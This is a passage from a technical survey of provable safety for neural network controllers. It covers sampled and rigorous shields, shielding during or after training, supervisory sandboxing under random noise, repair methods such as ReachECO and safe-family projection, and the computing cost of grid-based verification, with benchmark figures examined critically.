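Sampling can miss edges. In the running example, suppose a program samples only the two ends of the cell from 0.5 to 1 under u = −0.5. Those two states move to 0.3 and 1.1, so the program misses the edge from the cell to itself. That edge is harmless, but a missing edge to a losing cell would make the shield certify a dangerous action as safe. The proof above therefore does not apply to sampled shields, and their safety has to be tested.

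Brorholt and colleagues tested the shields with an agent that acts at random, since a trained one might rarely need correcting. With cells of width 0.02, they found an unsafe run at n = 2 but none at n = 4, where computing the shield took 2 minutes 14 seconds. They also computed a rigorous shield with the reachability tool JuliaReach, which needed cells of width 0.01 and took 41 hours. Sampling the same grid with n = 4 took 19 minutes, and the two shields largely agreed.

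The tests used a million runs per shield. A million runs without a violation show, with 99 percent confidence, that at least 99.9995 percent of runs are safe. That bound still allows one failure in about 190,000 runs, or nine months of continuous play at two minutes per run. (The paper gives 99.9999 percent for the ball, which would take several million runs.) The bound also holds only for the agent tested. A network would fail more often than a random agent if it steered toward a missing edge more often, so the sampled shield lacks the exact shield's main strength, a guarantee for every policy.

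### Shielding during training or afterwards

Alshiekh and colleagues describe how an engineer can add a shield to a finished network or train the network with the shield in place. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield corrects the agent's choice, and also works with a fixed policy trained without a shield. If the agent ranks its actions, the post-posed shield can apply the highest-ranked safe one.

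With a post-posed shield, the training algorithm must assign a reward to any action the shield blocks. It can penalize the agent for the blocked action, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Or it can give the blocked action the reward of its replacement, but then training doesn't discourage the agent from choosing it. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

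Brorholt and colleagues compared a shield that was present during training with one added afterwards. The table shows their results for a car that must follow another as closely as possible without crashing. A lower cost is better. For the shield added afterwards, they tried four ways of selecting an action when several were safe.

| Shield | Choice among safe actions | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
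| Added after training | random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Added after training | fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Added after training | lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Added after training | the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Present during training | left to the agent | 6,912 | not applicable |

Training with the shield reduced the cost by 39 percent, whereas adding the shield after training reduced it by only 5 percent, even with the best selection rule. This is probably because an agent trained without a shield learns to rely on actions that the shield later blocks. An agent trained with a shield learns the best behavior the shield allows and doesn't spend time exploring states it will never visit. The other benchmarks showed the same tendency.

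Without a shield, agents trained with small penalties for unsafe behavior had the lowest costs but violated safety. Larger penalties made violations rarer but did not eliminate them, so penalties could not replace a shield.

Adding a shield to an existing network is the only option that needs no further training, but these figures suggest that the loss of performance can be large. Retraining under the shield should recover much of it. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) builds the correction into the network as a projection layer, so that training can take it into account. The permitted set may consist of several separate polyhedra, which covers cases like the car that can pass an obstacle on either side. On simple benchmarks, its policies stayed safe throughout the verified sets.

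### Better coordinates and smaller tables

Finer grids reduce unnecessary interventions, but the number of cells grows quickly. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the coordinates so that a coarse grid fits the plant's motion.

They illustrate the idea with a point that circles the origin, where there is a round obstacle. The point is safe forever if it starts outside the obstacle. On a square grid with cells of width 1, however, every cell can reach a cell that touches the obstacle in one or more steps, so the winning set is empty. In polar coordinates, the radius never changes, so cells at a safe radius lead only to other cells at the same radius, and the coarse grid works.

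The program finds a cell's successors in the new coordinates by mapping the cell back to the original coordinates, applying the plant's equations and mapping the result to the new coordinates. The guarantee carries over to the original system as long as the program computes the sets of successors rigorously, but the experiments again used sampling.

For the bouncing ball, replacing the height with the mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air, shrank the grid from 520,000 cells to 650. The computation took 1.3 seconds. The paper compares this with an earlier time of 19 minutes, but that was for a grid of 3.6 million cells. A grid of 900,000 cells took just over two minutes, so the speedup is probably closer to a hundredfold than a thousandfold. Using energy and height as the coordinates made every cell unsafe, because the two values do not determine whether the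 ball is rising or falling.

A poorly fitting grid can make a shield reduce performance. In one example, a satellite earns rewards by visiting targets and must avoid several obstacles. It scored 1.123 on average without a shield, 0.786 with a shield on the original grid, and 1.499 with a shield in polar coordinates. The polar grid also had fewer cells, 27,300 instead of 176,400. The loss of performance in this case therefore came from the original grid rather than from shielding itself.

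When no helpful coordinates are known, they can sometimes be fitted. For a pole balanced on a cart, the researchers ran the safety algorithm for just three rounds on a coarse grid, fitted a polynomial to the boundary between the permitted actions, and used the distance from that curve as a new coordinate. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400.

A fine grid also produces a large table, which may not fit on an embedded processor. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes sampled shields for models written in the verification tool Uppaal and then compresses them. The compression algorithm starts from one cell and extends it into a larger box as long as all cells inside permit the same actions. It repeats this until boxes cover the whole grid, then stores the boxes as a decision tree. The compressed shield permits exactly the same actions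 as the original.

| Model | Cells | Regions after compression | Computing the shield | Compressing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| DC-DC boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Each shield completed 10,000 test runs without a violation, which limits its failure rate to about 0.05 percent of runs with 99 percent confidence. Combining the compression with the energy coordinate produced a shield of just 79 regions for the ball.

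The tool leaves some decisions that affect safety to the user. If a simulation leaves the grid, the tool stops with an error by default, but the user can instead declare everything outside the grid safe. Users can also omit variables from the grid, and a poor choice can make the shield unsound.

### Random disturbances and a tolerated risk

The disturbances so far have been bounded, but Gaussian noise, a common model of wind and sensor error, is unbounded. Every input can then lead out of the safe set with some small probability, so no cell has a certified action and the winning set is empty. Over an infinite time, a violation is certain, so a useful guarantee has to limit the probability of a violation within a fixed time.

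*Safe-Visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture that provides such a guarantee. The user chooses a time horizon of H steps and a tolerated probability η of violating the specification. At every step, a *safety advisor* computes a fallback input, and a *supervisor* sends the plant either the network's input or the advisor's.

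Both components use a finite model whose edges carry probabilities. An *(ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic relation* connects this model to the plant. It pairs real states x with model states x̂ so that:

- the outputs of paired states differ by at most ε, and
- for every model input û, the plant has an input u after which the two next states are again paired with probability at least 1 − δ.

The initial states must also be paired. Without noise and with δ = 0, this is an approximate form of alternating simulation. As with alternating simulation, the controller must run the model alongside the plant. An *interface function* translates û into the real input u, often by adding a correction proportional to the difference between x and x̂.

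The advisor minimizes the probability of a violation by working backward from the end of the horizon. Let Vₙ(x̂) be an upper bound on the probability of a violation in the remaining n steps. V₀ is 0 if every output within ε of the model's output is safe, and 1 otherwise. For the simple task of staying in a safe set, the recursion for states that are still safe is

Vₙ₊₁(x̂) = min over û of [(1 − δ) · Σ Vₙ(x̂′) · P(x̂′ | x̂, û) + δ],

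where the sum runs over all possible next states x̂′ and P gives their probabilities. The last term assumes the worst whenever the pairing breaks. It adds up quickly: with δ = 0.001 and 600 steps, it alone raises the bound to 45 percent. Long tasks therefore need a δ very close to zero. This is possible even with Gaussian noise, because the analysis can give the plant and the model the same noise, which then cancels out of the difference between them.

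The supervisor applies two tests to the network's input. First, some model input must keep the real and model states paired with probability at least 1 − δ. Second, the estimated probability of a violation must not exceed η. This estimate is

1 − (probability of having stayed safe so far) × (probability of staying safe from now on),

where the first factor is computed from the steps already taken, and the second assumes that the plant receives the network's input now and the advisor's inputs for the rest of the horizon. If either test fails, the plant receives the advisor's input.

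Risk from earlier steps counts toward the tolerated probability η. Suppose η = 0.01 and the steps so far carried a total risk of 0.004. The supervisor accepts an input that leaves a future risk of 0.005, because the total risk would be 1 − 0.996 × 0.995, or about 0.009. It rejects an input that leaves a future risk of 0.007, because the total would be about 0.011. A larger η lets the supervisor accept more of the network's inputs. The smallest possible η is the risk that remains when the advisor controls the plant all the time.

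Zhong and colleagues tested the architecture on a simulated electric motor that had to keep its speed and current within limits for seven minutes. They set η to 0.001 and used a network trained by reinforcement learning. On its own, the network violated the specification in all 100,000 runs. With the supervisor, every run was safe and the plant received 85 percent of the network's inputs. The grid needed only 1,600 cells. Refining the grid from 10 to 60 divisions per variable reduced ε from 0.50 to 0.08 and strengthened the guarantee, but raised the supervisor's computing time from 0.24 to 0.50 milliseconds per step.

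The method assumes that the probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead lets an adversary choose them. Its shields, also computed on a finite abstraction, must leave the agent a permitted way to continue whatever the adversary chooses.

### The quadrotor experiment

*Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extended the architecture to plants with an opponent and tested it on a real quadrotor drone. The drone had to stay above a moving ground vehicle for one minute, within 0.5 meters in both the north and east directions. The vehicle was the opponent and could accelerate at up to 0.6 meters per second squared. Stricter limits also applied in the north direction for the two steps after the drone came within 0.3 meters of the vehicle.

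Each direction had a separate model, with the relative position and velocity as state variables. The cells measured 0.02 in each variable, which gave 2,000 cells per direction. The relation had ε = 0.067 and δ = 0, and the tolerated probability was 1 percent.

In simulation, the unverified controller chose accelerations at random. All 100,000 runs violated the specification without the supervisor, and none did with it. The supervisor still accepted about 70 percent of the random inputs in each direction. This shows that the architecture can keep a very bad controller within the specification, but it is little evidence of how often the supervisor would accept a good controller's inputs.

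In the real flights, a trained network chose target positions and a simple controller steered the drone toward them. The network performed worse than in simulation because the drone did not behave exactly like the model used in training. The drone left the permitted region when flown without the supervisor, but stayed inside with it. Each check took about 4 milliseconds of the 100 available. However, the supervisor accepted only 2.5 percent of the network's inputs in the east direction and 8 percent in the north, so the safety advisor was flying the drone almost all the time.

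## Repair: changing the controller itself

A shield corrects a faulty policy each time the fault comes up but leaves the policy unchanged. *Repair* changes the controller itself, so that the plant can run safely without a supervisor. Kresse and colleagues define the task for controllers that apply one fixed input in each cell. They start from a controller that failed verification, a set of initial states, an unsafe set, and a finite list of replacement inputs. In each cell, a repair either keeps the original input or swaps it for one from the list. The repair succeeds if the new controller passes verification, and it should preserve as much of the old behavior as possible.

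With a quantizer in front of it, the bad policy of the running example (k = 0.5) needs new inputs in only two of the six cells between −1.5 and 1.5. It fails because it applies −0.625 in the cell from 1 to 1.5. Replacing this with −0.9, and 0.625 with 0.9 in the mirror-image cell, gives every cell in the winning set a certified input, so the loop is safe from all six cells.

Retraining also changes the controller, as in COSYNNC's loop of training and verification, but each weight adjustment can affect the output in many cells at once. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) warn in *Safe-by-Repair* that repeated retraining can keep restoring one safety property while breaking another. Fine-tuning on counterexamples is also not guaranteed to finish.

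### Why correcting the last step is not enough

Changing only the last input before a violation is often too late to prevent it. In the earlier example, a weak input of −0.1 at x = 1.2 moves the state to 1.82. Applying full force from there only delays the exit, as the state moves to 1.91 and then to 2.06.

If the losing states are known, a program can change the input at the step where the trajectory first enters them. Otherwise, it can search backward from the violation. At 1.91, no input gives even one safe step. At 1.82, the program needs two safe steps in a row and finds only one. At 1.2, it needs three, and the input −1 gives them by moving the state to 0.92. The required number of steps grows by one each time the program moves back, because the repaired run has to get past the time of the original violation.

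Kresse and colleagues combine the two ideas in a program called ReachECO, which searches backward and records losing states as it finds them.

### A controller made of lookup tables

ReachECO repairs *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (DWCs), which Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, developed for cheap, fast hardware. A DWC computes its output in three stages:

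1. It compares each state variable with a list of thresholds and writes one bit per threshold. With thresholds at −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the state 0.7 becomes 1111100.
2. Two layers of small lookup tables process the bits. Each table reads six bits and stores one output bit for each of the 64 possible combinations.
3. For each control input, the circuit counts the ones in a group of output bits, and a final table converts the count into a control value.

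All states in a cell produce the same bits, so the controller in effect contains its own quantizer. Because lookup tables have no useful gradients, training uses approximate ones to learn the table entries and which bits each table reads.

On four of five simulated robots, DWCs earned about as much reward as ordinary networks. On the fifth, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, their median reward was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for ordinary networks. DWCs took 20 to 30 nanoseconds per decision on a programmable chip.

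ReachECO's search requires only that the controller be constant on each cell. It does not repair ordinary ReLU networks, because their output varies within a cell, but it should also work for a ReLU network behind a quantizer, with the corrections stored in a table. Kresse and colleagues tested it only on DWCs.

### From a failed check to a circuit patch

ReachECO alternates between verification and search:

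1. **Forward analysis.** Starting from boxes of initial states, the program computes where each box can go under the controller's input, including between samples, and cuts the result along the cell boundaries. A step fails if it touches the unsafe set on the way or ends in a state already known to be losing.
2. **Continuation game.** For each failing box, the program looks for a replacement input that makes the step safe, then for a safe input in every resulting box, and so on for the required number of steps.
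3. **Backtracking.** If this search fails, the program moves to the preceding box and requires one more safe step. It marks a box as losing if every replacement input leads entirely into losing states.
4. **Joint choice.** A constraint solver selects one input per cell so that all the games succeed together, preferring outputs close to the original ones.
5. **Renewed analysis.** Verification resumes from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

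The process ends when the reachable set stops growing, which proves safety for all time, or when the analysis reaches a preset number of steps.

The fourth step is necessary because the program solves the games separately, and two boxes in the same cell may need different inputs. As an extreme case, suppose one cell in the running example covered −1.6 to 1.6. The state 1.6 stays safe only with an input of at most −0.89, and −1.6 only with one of at least 0.89. To give the solver more options, the program stores every safe continuation it finds. If the games still conflict, it backtracks further and tries to intervene earlier. It returns "unknown" when it finds no safe continuation from an initial box, or when it cannot reconcile games that begin at the initial states.

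To limit the number of boxes, the program merges those in the same cell into one enclosing box. Merging can cause false alarms, so the program repeats a failing step without merging before treating the failure as a reason for repair.

The repair adds a few logic gates to the circuit. The threshold bits already identify the cell, so these gates can detect a repaired cell and look up its correction, which the circuit adds to the count of ones. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the output is unchanged. The name refers to *engineering change orders*, the chip industry's term for small late fixes to a finished design.

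### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is *sound*, meaning that if it returns a controller, no trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set within the certified time, which may be unlimited. The proof assumes that the computed sets omit no real trajectory and that the program recomputes every step a repair could affect. In tasks with a goal region, the guarantee ends when the trajectory reaches the goal.

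They also prove that the program terminates, provided that there are finitely many cells, replacement inputs, initial boxes and time steps, and that the solver finds a solution whenever one exists. Each repair adds a constraint that the failed controller violates. The program may later drop some constraints, but never those that begin at the initial states, which is enough to keep it from cycling endlessly among the finitely many possible controllers. The theorem gives little indication of speed. The running example, with five replacement inputs and eight cells, already has up to 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible controllers.

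The third theorem is about *completeness*. If the search tries every input, and some controller on the same cells passes the step-by-step check from all initial boxes, then ReachECO returns a certified repair. Trying every input is rarely practical, but a corollary shows that trying only the inputs used by that controller is enough.

This result depends on the computed successor sets, which may be too large, and on the losing set the program has accumulated. The program tests only the replacement inputs when deciding whether a state is losing, so if the list is short, it may mark a state as losing even though one of the controller's original inputs would have saved it. An "unknown" result therefore does not prove that repair is impossible.

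### Cruise control, docking and steering

The cruise-control benchmark has two state variables, the gap to the car in front and the relative speed. The losing set is known exactly. When the gap is closing at speed v, a crash is unavoidable if the gap is at most v²/200. This formula assumes braking at 100 meters per second squared, about ten times what a real car can do, so the experiment is more a test of the algorithm than a model of driving.

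Kresse and colleagues trained five DWCs, which crashed in 12 to 33 percent of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time from about 96 percent of the savable states in which the gap is closing. The running time depended heavily on the information the program had about the losing states. The table gives averages for gaps of up to 30 meters.

| Information about losing states | Repair and verification |
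|---|---|
| Unsafe set only, no learning | 163 s |
| Unsafe set only, losing states added during the search | 29 s |
| Part of the losing set computed in advance | 11 s |
| Exact losing set | 3 s |

With gaps of up to 100 meters, the games needed a horizon of at least 11 steps, and trying 11 inputs at every step was no longer feasible. When full braking was the only replacement input, ReachECO still succeeded without the losing set.

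The mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair with the exact losing set. The repair removed the crashes, each of which carries a 2,000-point penalty, without visibly lowering the scores of the other runs. The figures for all five controllers are consistent with runs without a crash scoring about the same before and after repair, and runs with a crash scoring about −1,900. The higher mean is therefore not evidence that the controllers drove better in general.

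The next table compares ReachECO with other ways of changing a controller, for gaps of up to 100 meters. The control input ranges from −1 to 1, and the last column shows the average change over all states.

| Method | Losing set given | Certified | Time | States with a new output | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
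| Fine-tuning a DWC | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning a ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| Local patches on a ReLU network | yes | no | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| Retraining a ReLU network with a safety reward | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

Fine-tuning the DWC changed its output almost everywhere, which supports the case for local repair. The ReLU rows are harder to compare because that network crashed in only 12.7 percent of runs before repair, so it had less to correct. Its local patches came from an existing tool, REASSURE, and were the smallest changes of all. However, the verifier could not handle the patched architecture, so it is unknown whether the patched network is safe.

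In the docking task, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it nears its partner. The controllers divide the four-dimensional state space into roughly 690 million cells. On this benchmark, CORA's reachable sets had exploded in size for the competition's own network. ReachECO certified three DWCs from a larger initial region than the competition's, following the spacecraft for more than 850 one-second steps until it docked. Each controller took 15 to 65 minutes to certify.

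Of the three docking controllers, one needed no changes and another needed changes to five cells. The third had broken the speed limit in 24 percent of simulated runs from the initial region. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001 percent of the total, but the patch needed about 6,400 lookup tables, three times as many as the controller's two layers contain. Correcting every cell from which a step could break the limit, including cells the controller never reaches, would have needed at least 120,000 tables.

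In the last benchmark, Car2D, a car steers around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but verification found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. Simulated runs almost never visit some of these cells. The original controller may have had rare faults there, or the computed sets may have been too large, in which case the repair changed behavior that was already safe.

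As Kresse and colleagues point out, a repaired DWC resembles a small shield built into the circuit. Its guarantee is narrower, however, because it covers one controller and one set of initial states, while a shield covers every policy from every cell in the winning set. Any further training also invalidates the repaired controller's guarantee.

### Training a ReLU network within a safe family

*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, by Sun and Shoukry, builds the correction into training for ReLU networks. A ReLU network applies one affine rule, u = Kx + b, in each of finitely many regions. The method labels the edges of its graph with sets of these rules instead of inputs. Sun and Shoukry form the sets by bounding K and b and dividing the allowed range into small boxes. The graph covers all permitted rules, so it works for every ReLU network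 within the bounds. For each cell that the usual safety algorithm keeps, the boxes that lead only to other kept cells form a *safe family*.

In the running example, the rules u = Kx with K between −0.66 and −0.6 are safe on the cell from 1 to 1.5, because they keep the successors between 0.94 and 1.5. Most of the inputs they produce would fail the inclusion test, which requires an input to be safe throughout the cell. The bad policy's rule, u = −0.5x, is outside this range and can take the state to 1.65.

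A *projection* moves the network into the family by changing the weights of its output layer. The regions do not change, because the hidden layers determine them, and K and b depend linearly on the output weights. A linear program can therefore find the projection that minimizes an upper bound on the change in output. The program may have no solution, for instance when all hidden neurons are inactive in some region, which makes K zero there whatever the output weights are.

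Each cell, or group of cells with the same box of rules, has its own small network, and fixed logic selects the right one at run time. An engineer can therefore retrain one network without changing the others.

The projection guarantees safety but not progress. Projecting −0.5x onto the family above, with b fixed at zero, gives u = −0.6x. The closed loop is then x⁺ = x, so the state stays safe but never gets closer to zero. To encourage progress, Sun and Shoukry choose the safe box that lets the largest part of each cell move toward the goal. Reaching the goal is guaranteed only if a separate check shows that each local network sends its entire cell into cells nearer the goal.

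They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in two workspaces, with 552 and 904 cells and 160 boxes of rules. Computing the graph took about two and four minutes, and training took 463 and 695 seconds, including a single projection at the end. Each local network had only four hidden neurons and learned to imitate an optimization-based controller. The robot avoided the obstacles and reached the goal in all the runs they present. Networks trained on the same data without the projection, the largest with three layers of 128 neurons, each collided from some starting points. A small physical car trained with the method drove several laps of a track safely.

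The graph construction scaled to a simple linear system with 10 state variables, taking under three hours. But that grid had only 17,664 cells, and each extra variable just doubled the number of cells. Most control tasks would need a much finer grid.

### Repairing a single counterexample

Santa Cruz and colleagues start from one state where the network is known to fail. They use *two-level lattice* networks, which compute the maximum of several minimums of affine functions. The policies of the running example have this form, since π(x) = max(−1, min(1, −kx)). Each affine function has its own row of weights, so the faulty function is easy to identify.

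The repair solves two convex optimization problems. The first finds the smallest change to the faulty function that makes the next state safe. The second adjusts the other functions so that the network still selects the corrected one at the state where the fault occurred. Bounds on the weights preserve an existing safety guarantee for a separate set of starting states over a finite horizon.

They tested this on a car model, having deliberately corrupted its training data so that the car steered into a forbidden zone. Solving the two problems took 1.89 and 6.53 seconds, and the repaired car stayed out of the zone in a 50-step simulation. The published weights show that the repair drastically changed the turn rate at the counterexample, from about 0.5 to −9.9 radians per second. The method minimizes the change in the weights, but a modest change in weights can cause a large change in behavior.

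The guarantee also covers only seven steps of 0.01 seconds for the set that was already safe, and only the next step for the counterexample, so the repair may just delay the violation. The method can miss a repair that exists, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### Repairing the proof after the world has changed

A controller that was safe when deployed can also become unsafe later, for instance because a new obstacle appears. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this case with a *barrier certificate* instead of a graph. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at most zero at every initial state and positive at every unsafe one. At every state x outside the unsafe set, it must also satisfy B(x⁺) ≤ λB(x), for a constant λ between 0 and 1. B then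 never becomes positive along a trajectory that starts at an initial state, so the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state.

The method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside the box, it first tries to adjust only the last layer of the certificate, using a linear program. If that fails, it also adjusts the policy, and as a last resort it retrains both within the box. Extra conditions keep the certificate valid when a trajectory enters or leaves the box.

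The method handled five new obstacles on each of four small benchmarks. The first obstacle took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and most later ones took less than 90 seconds because the program could reuse the previous repair. Lv and colleagues report an average speedup of 17.3 over full retraining, but this covers only the three cases in which retraining finished within two hours. The speedups in those cases were about 22, 26 and 3.5.

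After five obstacles, the repaired policies had lost 16.2 percent of their reward on average. Some loss is expected because any safe policy has to go around the obstacles.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield over 200 runs. On one benchmark with three obstacles, repair took 96 seconds in total, while the shield's checks and interventions took 573 seconds. At that rate, the shield uses more time than repair after about 33 runs, so a shield is the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears. The shield in this test succeeded in only 97 percent of runs, so it lacked the guarantee of a shield built on a sound abstraction.

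### The smallest repair

The smallest repair is easy to find when the controller is constant on each cell and must be safe from every cell in the winning set. That repair changes exactly the uncertified inputs, which occur in two cells in the running example.

A smaller set of starting states allows more repairs. If the state starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the quantized bad policy can keep its faulty inputs beyond 1 and −1, as long as the state never gets there. Changing the input from −0.375 to −0.6 in the cell from 0.5 to 1, and making the matching change in the mirror-image cell, keeps the state between −1 and 1. This repair also changes two cells, but it moves each input by 0.225 instead of 0.275. The controller is still unsafe if the state starts farther out.

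When the controller has to reach a target, repair becomes hard because the choices in different cells depend on each other. *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games* (Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli, 2023) proves that finding the fewest changes that turn a losing strategy into a winning one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The paper gives an exact algorithm that can take exponential time and a polynomial one that may change more than necessary. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) proves a similar result by relating the problem to breaking all the cycles in a graph with as few removals as possible. A strategy can miss its target by getting stuck in a cycle, and a single change may break several cycles.

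ReachECO therefore gives its solver 60 seconds to search for the repair closest to the original controller and uses the best one found. The repair to the docking controller changed 3,309 cells, and a smaller one may well exist.

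## What the guarantee costs and what it assumes

A grid that divides each axis into 100 parts has 10⁴ cells for a plant with two state variables and 10¹² for a plant with six. Synthesis considers every combination of input values in every cell. Two control inputs with ten values each give 100 combinations, so the two grids have 10⁶ and 10¹⁴ cell-input pairs. Each pair also has more successors in higher dimensions, because a successor box that touches only two cells along each axis touches four cells in two dimensions and 64 in six. The smaller graph therefore has 4 million edges and the larger one 6.4 × 10¹⁵. Reissig and colleagues built the graph for their landing aircraft at about 14 million edges per second, and at that rate the larger graph would take almost 15 years to build.

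Verifying a fixed policy takes less work, because a quantized network has only one input per cell. One of Jia and Rinard's networks processed 860,672 grid points in 0.38 seconds. At that speed, 10¹² cells would take about five days on one processor core, and the winning set would fill 125 gigabytes at one bit per cell. A seventh state variable would raise these figures to 500 days and 12.5 terabytes.

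### Methods that need no grid

CLIPPER, a bounded-horizon verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, follows one set of initial states for a fixed number of steps. It divides the set only where its bounds are too loose, so the computation it needs depends mainly on the horizon, the network and the shape of the motion. It handled 10 of the 12 instances in the 2025 competition suite. The table shows some of the results.

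| Task | State variables | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no verdict |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no verdict |

The number of state variables does not predict these times well. CLIPPER encloses each reachable set in a box, which fits badly when the motion rotates the set, as with a turning vehicle, so the program has to split more often. On the docking plant, the cell-based check of Kresse and colleagues succeeded for more than 850 steps, but the controllers were constant on each cell.

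Certificates avoid both the grid and the time limit. Abate describes a way to find one using two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a neural network to meet the certificate's conditions at finitely many states. The verifier, typically a solver for logical formulas over real numbers, then searches the whole domain for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and retrains the network. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid throughout the domain.

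In the running example, the function |x| is a certificate that needs no training. Under the good policy (k = 1), |x| never increases while |x| ≤ 5/3, so every trajectory that starts in [−5/3, 5/3] stays safe forever. The eight-cell grid could prove this only for [−1.5, 1.5].

Such a function is much harder to find for most plants, and Abate calls for more scalable methods. A failed search also proves nothing about the policy. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, certificates can be conservative and are often harder to construct for complex specifications.

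A grid is therefore the best choice for plants with up to three or four state variables, especially if the engineer also wants a shield or a repair, since the same computation yields the certified actions. A bounded-horizon verifier suits a task, such as a landing, that starts in a small set of states and ends. A certificate suits an endless task with too many variables for a grid, provided the specification is simple. It can also support a shield if it guarantees that a suitable input always exists, but the shield must then solve an optimization problem at every step instead of looking up an action in a table.

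### Making the grid affordable

Most of the state space usually doesn't need the finest cells. Mascot, an extension of SCOTS, keeps several layers of grids and computes the edges of a finer layer only where the coarser ones fail. In the running example, cells of width 0.125 would enlarge the winning set to [−1.625, 1.625], but a uniform grid would need 32 of them. Dividing only the two outermost cells and keeping the six inner ones gives the same winning set with 14 cells. The reduction can be larger in higher dimensions. In six dimensions, halving the cell width everywhere multiplies the number of cells by 64, but if only 5 percent of the cells need it, the total grows about fourfold.

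A trained network can reduce the number of inputs to consider. *NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) evaluates a network at the center of each cell and builds edges only for the network's output and a few nearby inputs. With two control inputs of 21 values each, allowing at most one step up or down from the network's output for each input reduces the combinations per cell from 441 to nine. If no controller built from these inputs is good enough, the program trains a network to imitate the best one found, improves that network with further training and searches again. Sun and Shoukry report speedups of more than 50 times, and in some cases more than 100 times, on high-dimensional systems.

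The final controller is a table of inputs close to the network's own, so the method resembles a repair. However, its guarantee is weaker than the one from a safety game because it only bounds the probability of success within a limited time, averaged over all starting cells. An average of 95 percent could mean that every start succeeds 95 percent of the time, or that one start in 20 always fails.

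Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, address memory instead. They replace the stored edges with a small neural network and correct its errors, so that the graph still contains every edge of the original:

1. Build the abstraction and store it on disk. For each cell-input pair, describe the successors by a box with center c and radius r.
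2. Train a network on all the pairs to predict c and r.
3. Run the trained network on every pair again. For each state variable, record the largest error in the center, e_c, and the largest error in the radius, e_r.
4. During synthesis, use the predicted center, and add e_c + e_r to the predicted radius.

The corrected box always contains the true one, because the predicted center is off by at most e_c, the predicted radius is too small by at most e_r, and the added margin covers the worst combination of the two errors. Step 3 checks every pair the network will receive, so this containment doesn't depend on the network generalizing well.

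In the running example, the input −0.5 takes the cell from 0.5 to 1 into a box with center 0.7 and radius 0.4. Suppose the network predicts a center of 0.72 and a radius of 0.37, and the largest errors over all pairs are 0.03 for the center and 0.04 for the radius. Adding both errors to the predicted radius gives a corrected radius of 0.44, and the resulting box from 0.28 to 1.16 contains the true one, from 0.3 to 1.1. Both boxes touch the same three cells, so the correction adds no edges.

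Elsewhere, the same correction can shrink the winning set. The cell from 1 to 1.5 stays in the set only because the input −1 keeps its successors between 0.6 and 1.4. If the network predicts a center of 1.03 and a radius of 0.42 for this cell and input, the corrected box reaches 1.52, and the safety algorithm removes the cell.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on tasks that require reaching a target and avoiding obstacles. A second corrected network predicts each cell's possible predecessors, so the search can work backward from the target. For a car with five state variables, the original graph needed 364 gigabytes, too much for their machine's memory, while the two networks needed 488 kilobytes. The correction increased the number of edges in the forward graph by 53 percent. Training took about 50 hours, and synthesis took another five.

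In this scheme, one poorly predicted pair enlarges every box. A second version avoids this by predicting the corners of each box as grid positions and storing the true edges for every pair where the prediction misses a successor. For the same car, this version added only 0.003 percent to the number of edges, but memory use rose to 33 megabytes. On a small pendulum problem, it reduced memory use only from 22.7 to 20.8 megabytes.

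They compress finished controllers similarly. A network chooses one input per cell, and a table lists the exceptions where that input is not permitted. For the five-variable car on a finer grid, the controller shrank from 47 gigabytes to a 1.5-megabyte network that was wrong in 0.45 percent of the winning cells. That size excludes the table of exceptions, which has at least 17,000 entries by the published counts. Because the network returns only one input per cell, it cannot replace a shield's list of certified actions. As with COSYNNC's networks, a user has to store the winning set separately.

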